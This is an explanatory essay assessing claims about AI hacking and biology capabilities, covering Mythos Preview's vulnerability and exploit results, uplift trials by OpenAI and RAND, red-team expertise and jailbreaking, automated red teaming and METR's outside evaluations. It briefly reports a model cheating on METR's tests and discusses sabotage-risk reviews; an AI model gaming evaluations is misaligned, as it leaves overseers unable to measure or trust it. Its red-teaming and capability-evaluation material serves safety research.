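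Fort later ran a control that weakens the FreeBSD result further. He gave models the repaired version of the code, and only one reliably identified it as safe. Three models reported a nonexistent flaw in every run. A model that calls both the broken and the repaired code vulnerable hasn't detected the flaw. Even a much better model could be useless on a whole program. If one function in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and a model catches it but also flags 5% of the sound functions, somebody has to read through about 500 false alarms to find it. Fort thinks this supports his argument, because the software that checks and sorts a model's reports then matters more than the model. That may be right, but it also means the small models hadn't matched Mythos on their own.

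Several critics who seemed to confirm AISLE's finding were repeating it. Newport lists a similar result from the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as separate evidence, but a reader pointed out that the Hugging Face head had been describing AISLE's experiment. Newport also quotes Schneier, who is apparently an adviser to AISLE and whose essay with Lie cites the company. So three of Newport's sources seem to rely on one experiment by a company that gains customers if people believe that cheap models and good software are enough. Schneier and Lie's essay is milder than Newport's quotation suggests, and they write that Anthropic seems to be trying to act responsibly.

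Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, repeated the test without the hints. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes eight runs with each of five models, which had to find the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws. In one version the models received the whole file, and in another only the function with the flaw. The table shows how many of the eight runs had the right flaw as their main finding and explained a substantial part of it, for the three models from large American developers:

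| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8, in less detail |

No model gave a complete and correct account of the flaw in any run that started from the whole file. This supports Semgrep's argument that discovering a flaw is far harder than recognising one already located. But Opus 4.6 still had partial success after Semgrep took the hints away. Given only the function, it identified at least most of the OpenBSD flaw in every run, and all of it in one. Given the whole FreeBSD file, it reached the right function in seven runs out of eight, though only after first naming something else.

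Eight failed runs are also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 31%. Anthropic described one successful run out of about a thousand across OpenBSD, so Mythos may also miss this flaw most of the time. Semgrep didn't test Mythos, and without Mythos's success rate on the same file, we can't tell how far ahead of the other models it was.

Another security company, Vidoc Security, got a very different result with the same model and the same flaw. Its *We reproduced Anthropic’s Mythos findings with public models* argues that the abilities in question were already publicly available. The Decoder reports that Vidoc paired Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding agent and reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in three runs out of three. GPT-5.4 missed it every time. If Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to succeed with Semgrep's whole-file set-up and with Vidoc's, the chance that all three successes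 would come from Vidoc's runs would be 1 in 165. Something in the set-up evidently made a large difference, as Naptime did in the tests by Glazunov and Brand. Vidoc's title slightly overstates its results, since it counts cases in which the models only made progress. On one piece of cryptographic software, both models found the right part of the code but misunderstood the rule it was breaking.

AISLE then answered the complaint about hand-picked code. *System Over Model* describes how AISLE ran a simple scanner over the full core of FreeBSD and OpenBSD. The scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with a very small model. AISLE made no such claim about the OpenBSD flaw, which was the better test of whether Mythos had an advantage because Carlini and colleagues had called it "quite subtle".

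### The scan of curl

The best-known test on real software involved curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received it. After several weeks, someone who had access offered to run a scan for him. The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his security team spent hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability, with low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

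Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. Those tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those fixes were for confirmed vulnerabilities.

He also acknowledged that the earlier tools had found the easy bugs first, and that Mythos might do better on other software. He thought all modern models were good at finding flaws, and that any project that hadn't used them would probably find a huge number. His conclusion was reasonable as a judgement that Mythos offered curl little that other tools hadn't. The scan only searched for flaws, so his conclusion doesn't cover Mythos's ability to exploit them.

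Curl still had many vulnerabilities left to find, although many people had replied that a lack of them explained why Mythos found so little. On 24 June the project released a version that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, its highest number ever, including one that was 25 years old. Four were of medium severity and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. AISLE (2026) says it found six of the 18, including the 25-year-old one, and that researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

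In late May, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that he expected the flaws his team had confirmed by then to bring the year's total to 30. According to Stenberg, the total had reached 81 by November, so the team confirmed about 50 more flaws in the six months after the Mythos scan. Some may be in newer code, and many are minor, but the scan must have missed a good number of them.

The missed flaws are evidence against the idea that Mythos finds nearly everything, but they are weaker evidence that AISLE's system is better. AISLE had worked on curl since 2025, while the Mythos result came from one scan, run by an unnamed person with an unknown budget. Nobody has published a comparison in which both systems had the same code, time and money.

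Fort nevertheless argues that Mythos is not significantly better at finding unknown flaws than much cheaper models with a good scaffold. He cites a tracker at the University of California, Berkeley, on which AISLE ranks above Anthropic in four of eight categories, and he discloses that he founded AISLE. A ranking of companies by what they have found depends on how hard each one searched and which software it examined, as well as how good its model is.

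### Two versions of the model

Other sceptics compared test scores. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 post on the blog Point Estimate, put Mythos level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, on every hacking test that allowed a comparison. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, Mythos scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. In ten attempts each at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Mythos took over the whole network three times and GPT-5.5 twice. Even Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt.

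The post's author pooled the tests to estimate how far each model was ahead of the existing trend. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) made the same kind of estimate and got a much larger figure for Mythos:

| | *How good is Mythos?* (May) | Epoch AI (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, months ahead of trend | 0.75 | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5, months ahead of trend | 1.36 | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |
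| Evidence | AISI's tests, a Microsoft test and CyberGym | about 15 sets of tests |

Part of the difference comes from confusion over versions. Anthropic had given some testers an early, unfinished version of Mythos Preview before it gave a considerably stronger one to Glasswing participants in April. AISI's first results and Microsoft's came from the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The sceptics had read those results correctly, but Anthropic's partners were using the stronger version. When AISI tested it, the April version completed Cooling Tower, a harder network, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and none could still be luck, but the May post had counted the lack of any success on Cooling Tower as evidence against Mythos.

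More of the difference comes from the tests themselves. Microsoft's measures defence by having models write rules that detect attacks. CyberGym asks for an input that crashes a program, which is far short of a working exploit. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models are already close to the highest score CyberGym realistically allows. This is mainly because the instructions don't make clear that only the intended flaw counts, so a model may crash the program through a different one and get no credit. Point Estimate had called CyberGym a good test with room for higher scores, and used it as its best evidence against a large jump. But if scores are near the test's ceiling, two models can both get just over 80% and still differ greatly on harder work.

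AISI's networks had a different weakness as tests, because they had no active defenders and little defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. After the early tests, AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, "weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access to the network. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which Point Estimate quotes, made the much stronger claim that Mythos could "break into almost any computer on Earth".

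### Harder tests of exploits

In May, after weeks of argument about small models finding flaws, Anthropic said in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that it had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them. If so, AISLE's experiment didn't address the main reason for restricting the model. However, Anthropic's April post had emphasised both abilities, so critics can't be blamed for choosing the one that was easier to test.

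Cheng and colleagues reported results on two new sets of tests from university researchers. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws that Google has already fixed in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the repair, and has to build an exploit. A program checks for 16 separate abilities, so scoring doesn't depend on opinion. The last is the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. Mythos reached that stage on 21 of the 41 flaws across six attempts at each. No other model reached it with the same scaffold, though one did so twice with a private scaffold.

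A model might do well on old flaws by remembering published attacks. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's two creators, gives some evidence against this. In one case, he says, Mythos carried out a plan that he and another expert had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. He knew of no public description of it. This one case can't rule out memory in the other 20.

ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws that developers have already fixed, and gives each model two hours per flaw. Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited this way, so Mythos succeeded on about 27% of the exploitable ones. Some of the usual protections were off in these runs. Mythos was also one of two models that could often attack the core of an operating system, so at least one competitor had similar ability against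 that kind of target.

Anthropic's own test, SCONE-bench, requires models to find and exploit flaws in programs that hold digital currency. Mythos stole $35 million in simulation, 75% more than the next model. That percentage exaggerates the difference, because there were only 12 programs and a single valuable one can change the total. The number of programs exploited is more informative, and Mythos was the only model to exploit all 12, given eight attempts at each. The programs were all robbed in real life after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have read about the thefts.

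Epoch AI's estimate of seven months comes from an index of hacking ability that combines results like these. Most of the tests measure exploits, so the index doesn't show whether Mythos was as far ahead at finding flaws. Epoch AI names four sets of tests that account for much of the lead: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's networks. Anthropic itself ran Mythos on the first three. It gave its ExploitBench transcripts to the researchers who built that test, and they verified the results. That is a reasonable safeguard against false successes, but it can't show whether other developers' models would have done better if they had been set up as carefully.

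The lead over the trend is probably real, because even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is three months. The size of the lead is much less certain. The intervals for Mythos and GPT-5.5 overlap. Seven months of progress can also look like a sudden leap if a test has a threshold that models have only just begun to reach. On ExploitBench, a model that can do everything except the last step gets no credit for full control, and the next model may get that credit on half the flaws.

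### More flaws found, with more money spent looking

It is harder to say how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox and credited 271 of them to an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had previously used Opus 4.6 to report 112 bugs, all real. Mythos found more than twice as many in code that a strong model had already searched. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, although it didn't find any entirely new kinds of flaw.

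Other companies saw something similar. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks, though it used OpenAI's models as well as Mythos, so the result can't be attributed to Mythos alone.

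Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in model use to Glasswing, which makes the counts hard to interpret. If a company spends ten times as much as before on searching its code and finds three times as many flaws, the new model may be better, or the old one might have found the same flaws with the same budget. To find out which, the company would have to run both models on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI had no such data for most of the companies, and no test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. It therefore left open how much better Mythos was at finding flaws for a fixed budget.

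XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos, came closer to a direct comparison. It had Mythos and GPT-5.5 look for flaws in websites using only the source code, and Mythos did substantially better. XBOW called Mythos a major advance but thought GPT-5.5 was better value for most purposes because it was much cheaper to run. Epoch AI tried to confirm further details of XBOW's private tests and couldn't. XBOW also reports odds, which make differences near the top look large, since a rise from 80% to 90% more than doubles the odds of success, from 4 to 9.

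Later findings have weakened Epoch AI's inference from the curl scan that earlier AI tools seemed to have already found everything Mythos could have found there. Epoch AI published this on 11 June, two weeks before curl's record release. The flaws found since then show that many remained, but one scan isn't enough to determine how many of them Mythos would have found with more attempts.

Epoch AI suggests that Mythos may have helped companies more by reducing the work per flaw. A model that can build an exploit can use it to prove that a flaw is real and judge how serious it is. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so they knew which minor flaws to fix first. The curl report only partly fits this. Stenberg found the reports of ordinary bugs accurate, but Mythos was wrong about four of the five vulnerabilities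 it had called confirmed.

### Evidence since June

Anthropic's later scans of curl give some support to both sides. In November, the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source software, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives Stenberg's count: five real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 ordinary bugs and four mistaken reports. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a genuine problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg had recently become stricter about what counts as one, which lowers the figure somewhat. He considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

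Luna Tong, an Anthropic researcher, used the same service to find a curl vulnerability that Stenberg rated as high severity, the first with that rating since October 2023. He considers a successful attack unlikely in practice because many conditions have to hold at once. Still, none of the AI tools that had searched curl over the previous year had reported the flaw. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses, so the discovery is evidence of what Anthropic's systems could find by late 2026, but it doesn't show that the company's April claims about Mythos Preview were right.

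Semgrep's later comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, tested how well models find a common web flaw that lets users open records belonging to somebody else. A Mythos model ranked 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found. An older Claude model found 69% more, with the same rate of correct reports. Semgrep warns that the comparison was uneven because Mythos was looking for many kinds of flaw at once, inside an Anthropic security product, and Semgrep used a different method to score it. Still, the result suggests that a model with a large lead in building exploits does not necessarily lead at every kind of security work.

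Anthropic's claim about exploits has held up well. Mythos could build attacks that other models of the time almost never managed, and the best evidence comes from tests created after Anthropic made the claim. The sceptics were right that publicly available models were already good at finding flaws, and that Anthropic hadn't shown how much better Mythos was for the same money. They were wrong when they equated recognising a flaw in a few lines of selected code with finding it in an operating system, or mistook the early version's scores for the April model's. The most overstated claims came from commentators who concluded from Mythos's success against old flaws and undefended networks that it could break into almost anything.

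## How does the testers' expertise change what red teaming finds?

Curl's security team took hours to establish that only one of Mythos Preview's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities was real. A tester who didn't know curl might have counted all five. Testers' skills can also change a result in other ways, and people often group three different skills under the word "expertise".

Red teaming draws on three kinds of expertise. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the dangerous field, such as virology or exploit development. Skill with models is the ability to get useful work out of them by writing good prompts, building scaffolds and jailbreaking (finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Operational knowledge is knowledge of how real attackers work, including what they can buy, where they tend to give up and what gets them caught. Few people have all three. For example, a virologist may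 rarely use chatbots, and a skilled jailbreaker may not know whether a model's instructions would work.

### Where each skill matters

All three skills help a red team choose which threats to test. Domain experts know which steps of a project people usually fail at, and so where a model's help would matter. People with operational knowledge know which of those steps an attacker could avoid by buying something or picking an easier target. People skilled with models can tell which tasks a current model has some chance of completing.

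Skill with models matters most when the team questions the model, as Naptime's effect on GPT-4 Turbo's score showed. Domain knowledge also helps at this stage, because an expert notices when an answer skips the difficult part and knows what to ask next. Domain knowledge is nearly indispensable for recognising subtle errors. A novice can't tell a laboratory protocol with one wrong step from a correct one. A red team skilled only with models will therefore tend to count too many successes, unless a program can check the answers.

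Grading a whole plan takes both domain and operational knowledge. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, the RAND study of attack planning, had four biology experts and four security experts score most of the plans on a 9-point scale. They combined the average biology score B and the average operations score O into a viability score:

V = √(B × O)

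Multiplying the scores penalises a plan that is strong on one and very weak on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its plan got 2.37 rather than the 2.88 an ordinary average would have given. Graders who knew only about security would have considered it one of the best plans in the study.

The graders also met to discuss the plans, and whoever had given a plan the lowest score spoke first. Scores fell by more than half a point on average afterwards, presumably because graders pointed out flaws that others had missed. An expert grading alone may therefore be too generous.

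### Anthropic's early case for domain experts

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) was an early argument for using specialists in red teaming. Anthropic's previously published red teaming had relied on crowdworkers. For biology, the company spent more than 150 hours over six months working with leading biosecurity experts, who used a version of its model without the public version's monitoring and filters.

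The experts and Anthropic's staff began by defining which information would count as dangerous, in what combination, and how accurate and frequent it had to be. Causing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information, so one alarming answer is weak evidence of danger. The experts then learned to converse with the model and jailbreak it. Anthropic also wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could repeat on later models without needing the same people each time.

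The models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas studied. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone. But it published no test of this, and it listed measuring the speed-up against a search engine as an experiment it still wanted to run. The experts learned a good deal about what the models knew, but the claim that a model could speed up misuse rested on their judgement.

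By March 2025 Anthropic had added small controlled studies to the expert sessions. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that novices with the company's latest model did somewhat better than novices without it, but that even the best plan made with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The expert red-teamers reached "mixed" conclusions, and some saw improvements in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of weapons work. If experts disagree about the same model, a developer who consults only one or two may get a reassuring or alarming answer by chance.

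In 2023, Anthropic thought that domain experts and model experts together would need at least 100 hours with a model to understand its abilities in one field. Expert sessions today can be much shorter, such as SecureBio's 22 hours with GPT-5.5.

### OpenAI's trial of biologists and students

To find out whether experts gain more from a model than other people do, researchers have to give both groups the same tasks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that came close to this. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A randomly chosen half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone answered five written questions about different stages of creating a biological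 threat, and most finished in about three hours.

A virologist at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the grades. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

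Marcus objected to the statistics, accusing OpenAI of making its model look too safe. OpenAI had used a Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence from each test when researchers run many of them. With ten tests, for example, each has to reach a significance level of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. Marcus argued that the correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons and report whatever turns up, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question: whether the model made people more accurate. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

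Marcus has a good point, since a correction that guards against false alarms also makes a real danger easier to miss. OpenAI says conventional significance tests are badly suited to this work for that reason. But OpenAI measured five outcomes and doesn't seem to have named total accuracy as the main one beforehand. Choosing the main outcome after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely.

Two of his other arguments are weaker. The first is that more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 32 if the tasks were like separate coin tosses. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the group with GPT-4 happened to contain better biologists, it would tend to come out ahead on all five. The second is that on one task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 did without it. Given five successes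 in total, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

The statistical dispute is about whether GPT-4 helped at all. It is harder to establish whether it helped experts more than students, because the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The difference between the two groups' gains is also less certain than either gain alone. So the experts' larger gain could be due to their knowledge of biology, the research version or chance.

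In a small sample of conversations from the trial, the experts asked more detailed questions than the students. About half of the students used language models every day outside the trial, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no sign that prior experience improved accuracy, though the groups were too small to rule it out. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet, which suggests that even in 2024 the model could replace some domain knowledge, at least on written tasks.

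In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) criticised the marking scheme. A participant who left out an early step got no marks for later steps, however good they were. This is realistic, because a procedure with a missing step fails, but it gives similar marks to someone one correction away from success and someone who has no idea what to do. An attacker with a knowledgeable friend might easily make that correction.

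### RAND's extra teams

Mouton and colleagues looked at expertise from another direction by adding three teams with unusual skills to their 12 ordinary ones. The ordinary teams were supposed to combine a strategist, someone who knew some biology and someone who knew language models. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or models. A "black" team was highly experienced with models, including jailbreaking, but not with biology or operations. All three worked on the same scenario, so their scores can be set beside those of the ordinary teams that had it:

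| Team | Main skills | Access | Viability score (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | mixed | internet only | 3.57 |
| Ordinary | mixed | internet and model A | 2.37 |
| Ordinary | mixed | internet and model B | 3.24 |
| Crimson | operational | internet and model A | 2.12 |
| Crimson | operational | internet and model B | 1.25 |
| Black | models | internet and model B | 5.24 |

The black team's plan scored highest of all 15, but Mouton and colleagues read the chat logs, talked to the team, and found that its jailbreaking skill hadn't affected the result. The team had done well on biology by diligently reading published research on gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. It hadn't relied on the model for its main tactics either.

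The black team's score is also a little too high. The team started late, so only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. Taking off half a point would leave it at about 4.7, which is still the highest score for that scenario but lower than the 5.11 an ordinary team scored in an easier one.

The crimson teams' scores suggest that operational experience is of little use without the other two skills, even with access to a model. No crimson team worked without a model, so the scores don't show whether having one helped.

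Walsh concluded from the study that who is on a team probably matters more than whether the team has a language model. RAND thought so too, and the results fit this view. The best and worst teams with model B were about four points apart, while access to a model lowered scores by 0.22 on average. But we can't tell from one team of three which of its qualities mattered. The black team may simply have had three unusually thorough people. With only one team per condition in each scenario, the results of a study like this depend mostly on who happened to be on which team. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having the same people answer questions both with and without models.

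### When a model misleads biologists

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024, a group of scientists published a report warning that these bacteria could be catastrophic for humans, animals and plants. Esvelt, who co-wrote the report, used the weeks before its publication to test whether a model could reveal the danger to biologists who didn't know about it (*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, 2025).

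Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such a bacterium. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, and the other two could use only the web. The people with Claude averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the two without it averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36 on the same marking scheme. Because only two people worked without Claude, we can conclude almost nothing from the difference about whether the model lowered scores, but the model clearly didn't give these biologists the insight they lacked.

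The reason appears in the transcripts, where Sonnet often made the false claim that mirror bacteria couldn't grow in nature because they would lack usable nutrients. Most participants accepted this and reasoned from it. They were trained biologists, but they didn't have the specific knowledge needed to spot the error.

Esvelt then questioned Sonnet himself, trying not to give hints. He kept asking it for examples and extrapolations, and to reconsider its answers whether or not they were right. After 15 minutes, Sonnet's summary scored 80. When he did the same with Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, it kept answering that the bacteria couldn't survive and scored 5. If his questions had contained all the answers, Haiku would presumably have done better.

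They may still have contained some of them. Esvelt admits that he can't be sure both models got equal help, and that he almost certainly raised Sonnet's score by steering it away from the tangents that had distracted the participants. Knowing which tangents to avoid is domain knowledge. Sonnet also did at least part of the grading, including grading its own work. The experiment, which Esvelt calls a case study, consisted of one conversation per model about one threat.

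He suggests that models generally become able to explain a new threat first to people who already know about it, then to experts who don't, and finally to people with no expertise. If so, red teaming by the few people who know of a threat could give developers early warning. But a model could skip a stage, and then the warning would come too late. Developers would also have to persuade those people to test every new model and to trust the developers with the secret.

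### Skill with models in hacking contests

RAND's black team gained little from its skill with models, but it was using a chat window. In hacking, where testers can build a scaffold around the model, the same skill seems to matter far more. One research team reported that GPT-4o solved up to 40% of a popular set of hacking puzzles, and a later team got it to 92% after working for five weeks.

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of the AI safety group Palisade Research asked whether an open contest would do better than one organisation's own testers. In March 2025 they added AI tracks to two hacking competitions in which teams solve puzzles by finding a hidden piece of text, and offered $7,500 in prizes.

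For the first competition, the organizers chose 20 puzzles and expected AI to solve about half, based on an agent that Palisade had built earlier. That agent solved 14. Four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19. The best placed 20th among 403 registered teams, but more than half of those teams solved nothing. Among the teams that solved at least one puzzle, it was in the top 13%. Its developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold. Another entrant had spent 17 hours and also solved 19 puzzles, as did Palisade with an off-the-shelf coding agent and a suitable prompt. The puzzles were evidently too easy to show what difference the extra hours had made.

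The second competition was harder, and Palisade's poor results there are the best evidence for open contests. Its three agents solved five, three and two of the 62 challenges, mainly because Palisade hadn't designed them to interact with other machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. The agent with the 500-hour scaffold solved 20. If Palisade had run only its own agents, it would have reported that AI could solve 8% of the challenges, when a better-prepared team could already solve 32%.

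Entrants could build whatever they liked, so we can't tell from the contests how much of their success came from skill with models, knowledge of hacking, or the choice of model. The 17-hour entrant told his agent which tools to use, which takes some knowledge of both models and hacking. Security specialists also built AISLE's scanner, so an amateur shouldn't expect the same results from the same small models. Open contests also reveal only what people are willing to show. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build hacking agents, and none of them took part, though one company they hadn't invited did.

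### Automated red teams

Researchers have compared human and automated red teams directly, but mostly on how well they get past a model's safeguards, which doesn't measure dangerous capability. Automated attacks tend to succeed more often. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that substantially outperformed human red-teamers on one set of tests, but notes that this doesn't mean it is better everywhere. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports success rates of 69.5% for automated attempts and 47.6% for manual ones.

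We can't learn much about the best human testers from these averages. As *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out, open competitions attract many beginners, who pull down the human average, and an automated attacker can make far more attempts than a person. People who know how to automate an attack are probably also more skilled than those who type their prompts by hand.

Automated red teaming also has to determine whether an output is really dangerous. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses programs and other models to judge success, but acknowledges that for some goals only people with specialised expertise could tell whether the result was harmful. Esvelt proposes a compromise for biology, in which one model holds a huge number of conversations and a second, trained by an expert, checks them for signs of one particular threat. This would apply the expert's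 knowledge to far more conversations than the expert could review, but it would find only threats that somebody already knows about.

### How experts can be wrong in both directions

An expert who gets dangerous help from a model may have supplied part of the answer without noticing. The expert's success therefore doesn't show that anyone could get the same help, though people often infer that it does. The model in the earlier example is right about each step 80% of the time, so it gets a whole five-step procedure right only 33% of the time. If an expert catches three out of four errors and makes the model correct them, 95% of the steps will be right, and so will 77% of the procedures. The expert could truthfully report that the model usually produced a working procedure, but a novice with the same model would usually fail.

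A control group of experts without the model, like OpenAI's, keeps the experts' existing knowledge from being counted as the model's contribution, but this comparison measures uplift only for experts. Measuring uplift for novices requires testing novices, who may fail to use help that the model offers. Zhang and colleagues' participants, for example, scored lower with models than the models scored alone.

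People also make the opposite inference, that a model is harmless because it didn't impress the experts. One of RAND's teams said its model "just saves time" and didn't seem to have anything that wasn't in the literature. That is a fair complaint from someone who can find and understand the right paper, but someone who can't may get much more out of a plain summary of it. Zhang and colleagues' novices may have gained much of their accuracy from such summaries.

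Experts can misjudge a danger for reasons unrelated to models. All 43 scientists behind the warnings about mirror bacteria were at first sceptical that the organisms could flourish in the wild. If a model had told them before they investigated that the bacteria could, some would probably have marked its answer wrong. Experts can also misjudge novices. The forecasters of Active Site's laboratory trial expected about twice as many people to succeed without a model as actually did.

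The right testers depend on the claim. For a rule-out claim, a developer needs the people most skilled in both the field and the use of models, so that their failure implies less skilled attackers would fail too. A group of virologists who rarely use chatbots could fail where a biology student who uses one every day would succeed, and OpenAI's trial suggests that such virologists were common in 2024. For a claim that a model helps novices, a developer needs to test novices, and success by experts is only a reason to run that trial. If the novices fail, that is little evidence about what trained biologists, who might also want to do harm, could do with the model.

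### Do stronger models make expertise less important?

Anthropic engineers with no security training got Mythos Preview to produce a working exploit overnight. According to Carlini and colleagues, finding almost all of the vulnerabilities the model identified took no human help after the first prompt. That is a big change from 2024, when Glazunov and Brand had to build a special scaffold to get good results on small practice programs.

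Specialists still did much of the work around the model. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory flaws partly because their team had long experience of exploiting them and could check the findings quickly. They also warn that they may eventually have to relax their contractors' review of the model's reports, because the model can produce reports faster than people can check them. Stronger models have therefore reduced the need for expertise in questioning them, but so far have increased the demand for expertise in checking their results.

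Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether a user's knowledge of biology still makes a difference. They had agents built on seven leading models operate specialised biological software, and gave them prompts with increasing biological detail to imitate increasingly knowledgeable users. The extra detail generally helped when the agents worked on a harmless fluorescent protein, but many models seemed to do worse with it on another protein. The agents often failed because they mishandled data or got stuck while running the software, and biological detail doesn't help with those problems. Lee and colleagues conclude that even users with deep knowledge of biology may struggle to predict what information an agent needs.

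That makes domain knowledge a less reliable advantage when writing prompts, but Lee and colleagues didn't test whether a novice could tell a good design from a bad one. Anthropic's engineers could check whether their exploit worked by running it. If they had asked for a laboratory protocol, they would have needed a biologist to assess it or weeks in a laboratory to test it.

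## Do outside evaluators reach the same conclusions as developers?

How much outside evaluators can conclude depends on the access a developer gives them. The developer may let them use the public model, an early version or a version that rarely refuses, and may also share internal data or let them question staff. METR has had unusually deep access to Anthropic. In November 2026 it agreed with the company that the risk from models doing AI research had been low that summer, but thought Anthropic had understated how much the research was speeding up.

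### What evaluators are given

Evaluators who test the public model can show that a capability is available to the public, because an attacker could get past the same safeguards. If they fail to elicit the capability, they can't tell whether the model lacked it or the safeguards worked. They also can't start testing until the model is released, so a worrying result comes too late to prevent the release.

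Outside evaluators can start sooner if they get an early version of a model, but the finished model may be different. AISI's first results for Mythos Preview, for example, came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic gave its partners. A version that rarely refuses helps evaluators tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. METR had such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol but still couldn't measure the model reliably because it cheated.

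Tests of a model also can't establish much about how it is changing the company that built it. To find out whether AI is speeding up a company's research, evaluators need internal data, such as the scores of unreleased models and the computing power used to train them. Evaluators see only the data that the company has recorded and is willing to hand over. Staff can explain the data, but they may be wrong about their own work.

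Anthropic has widened METR's access over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, then gave METR more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. That let METR check Anthropic's argument, and a year later METR had enough data to make its own estimate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

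METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly, perhaps before anyone has tested for them.

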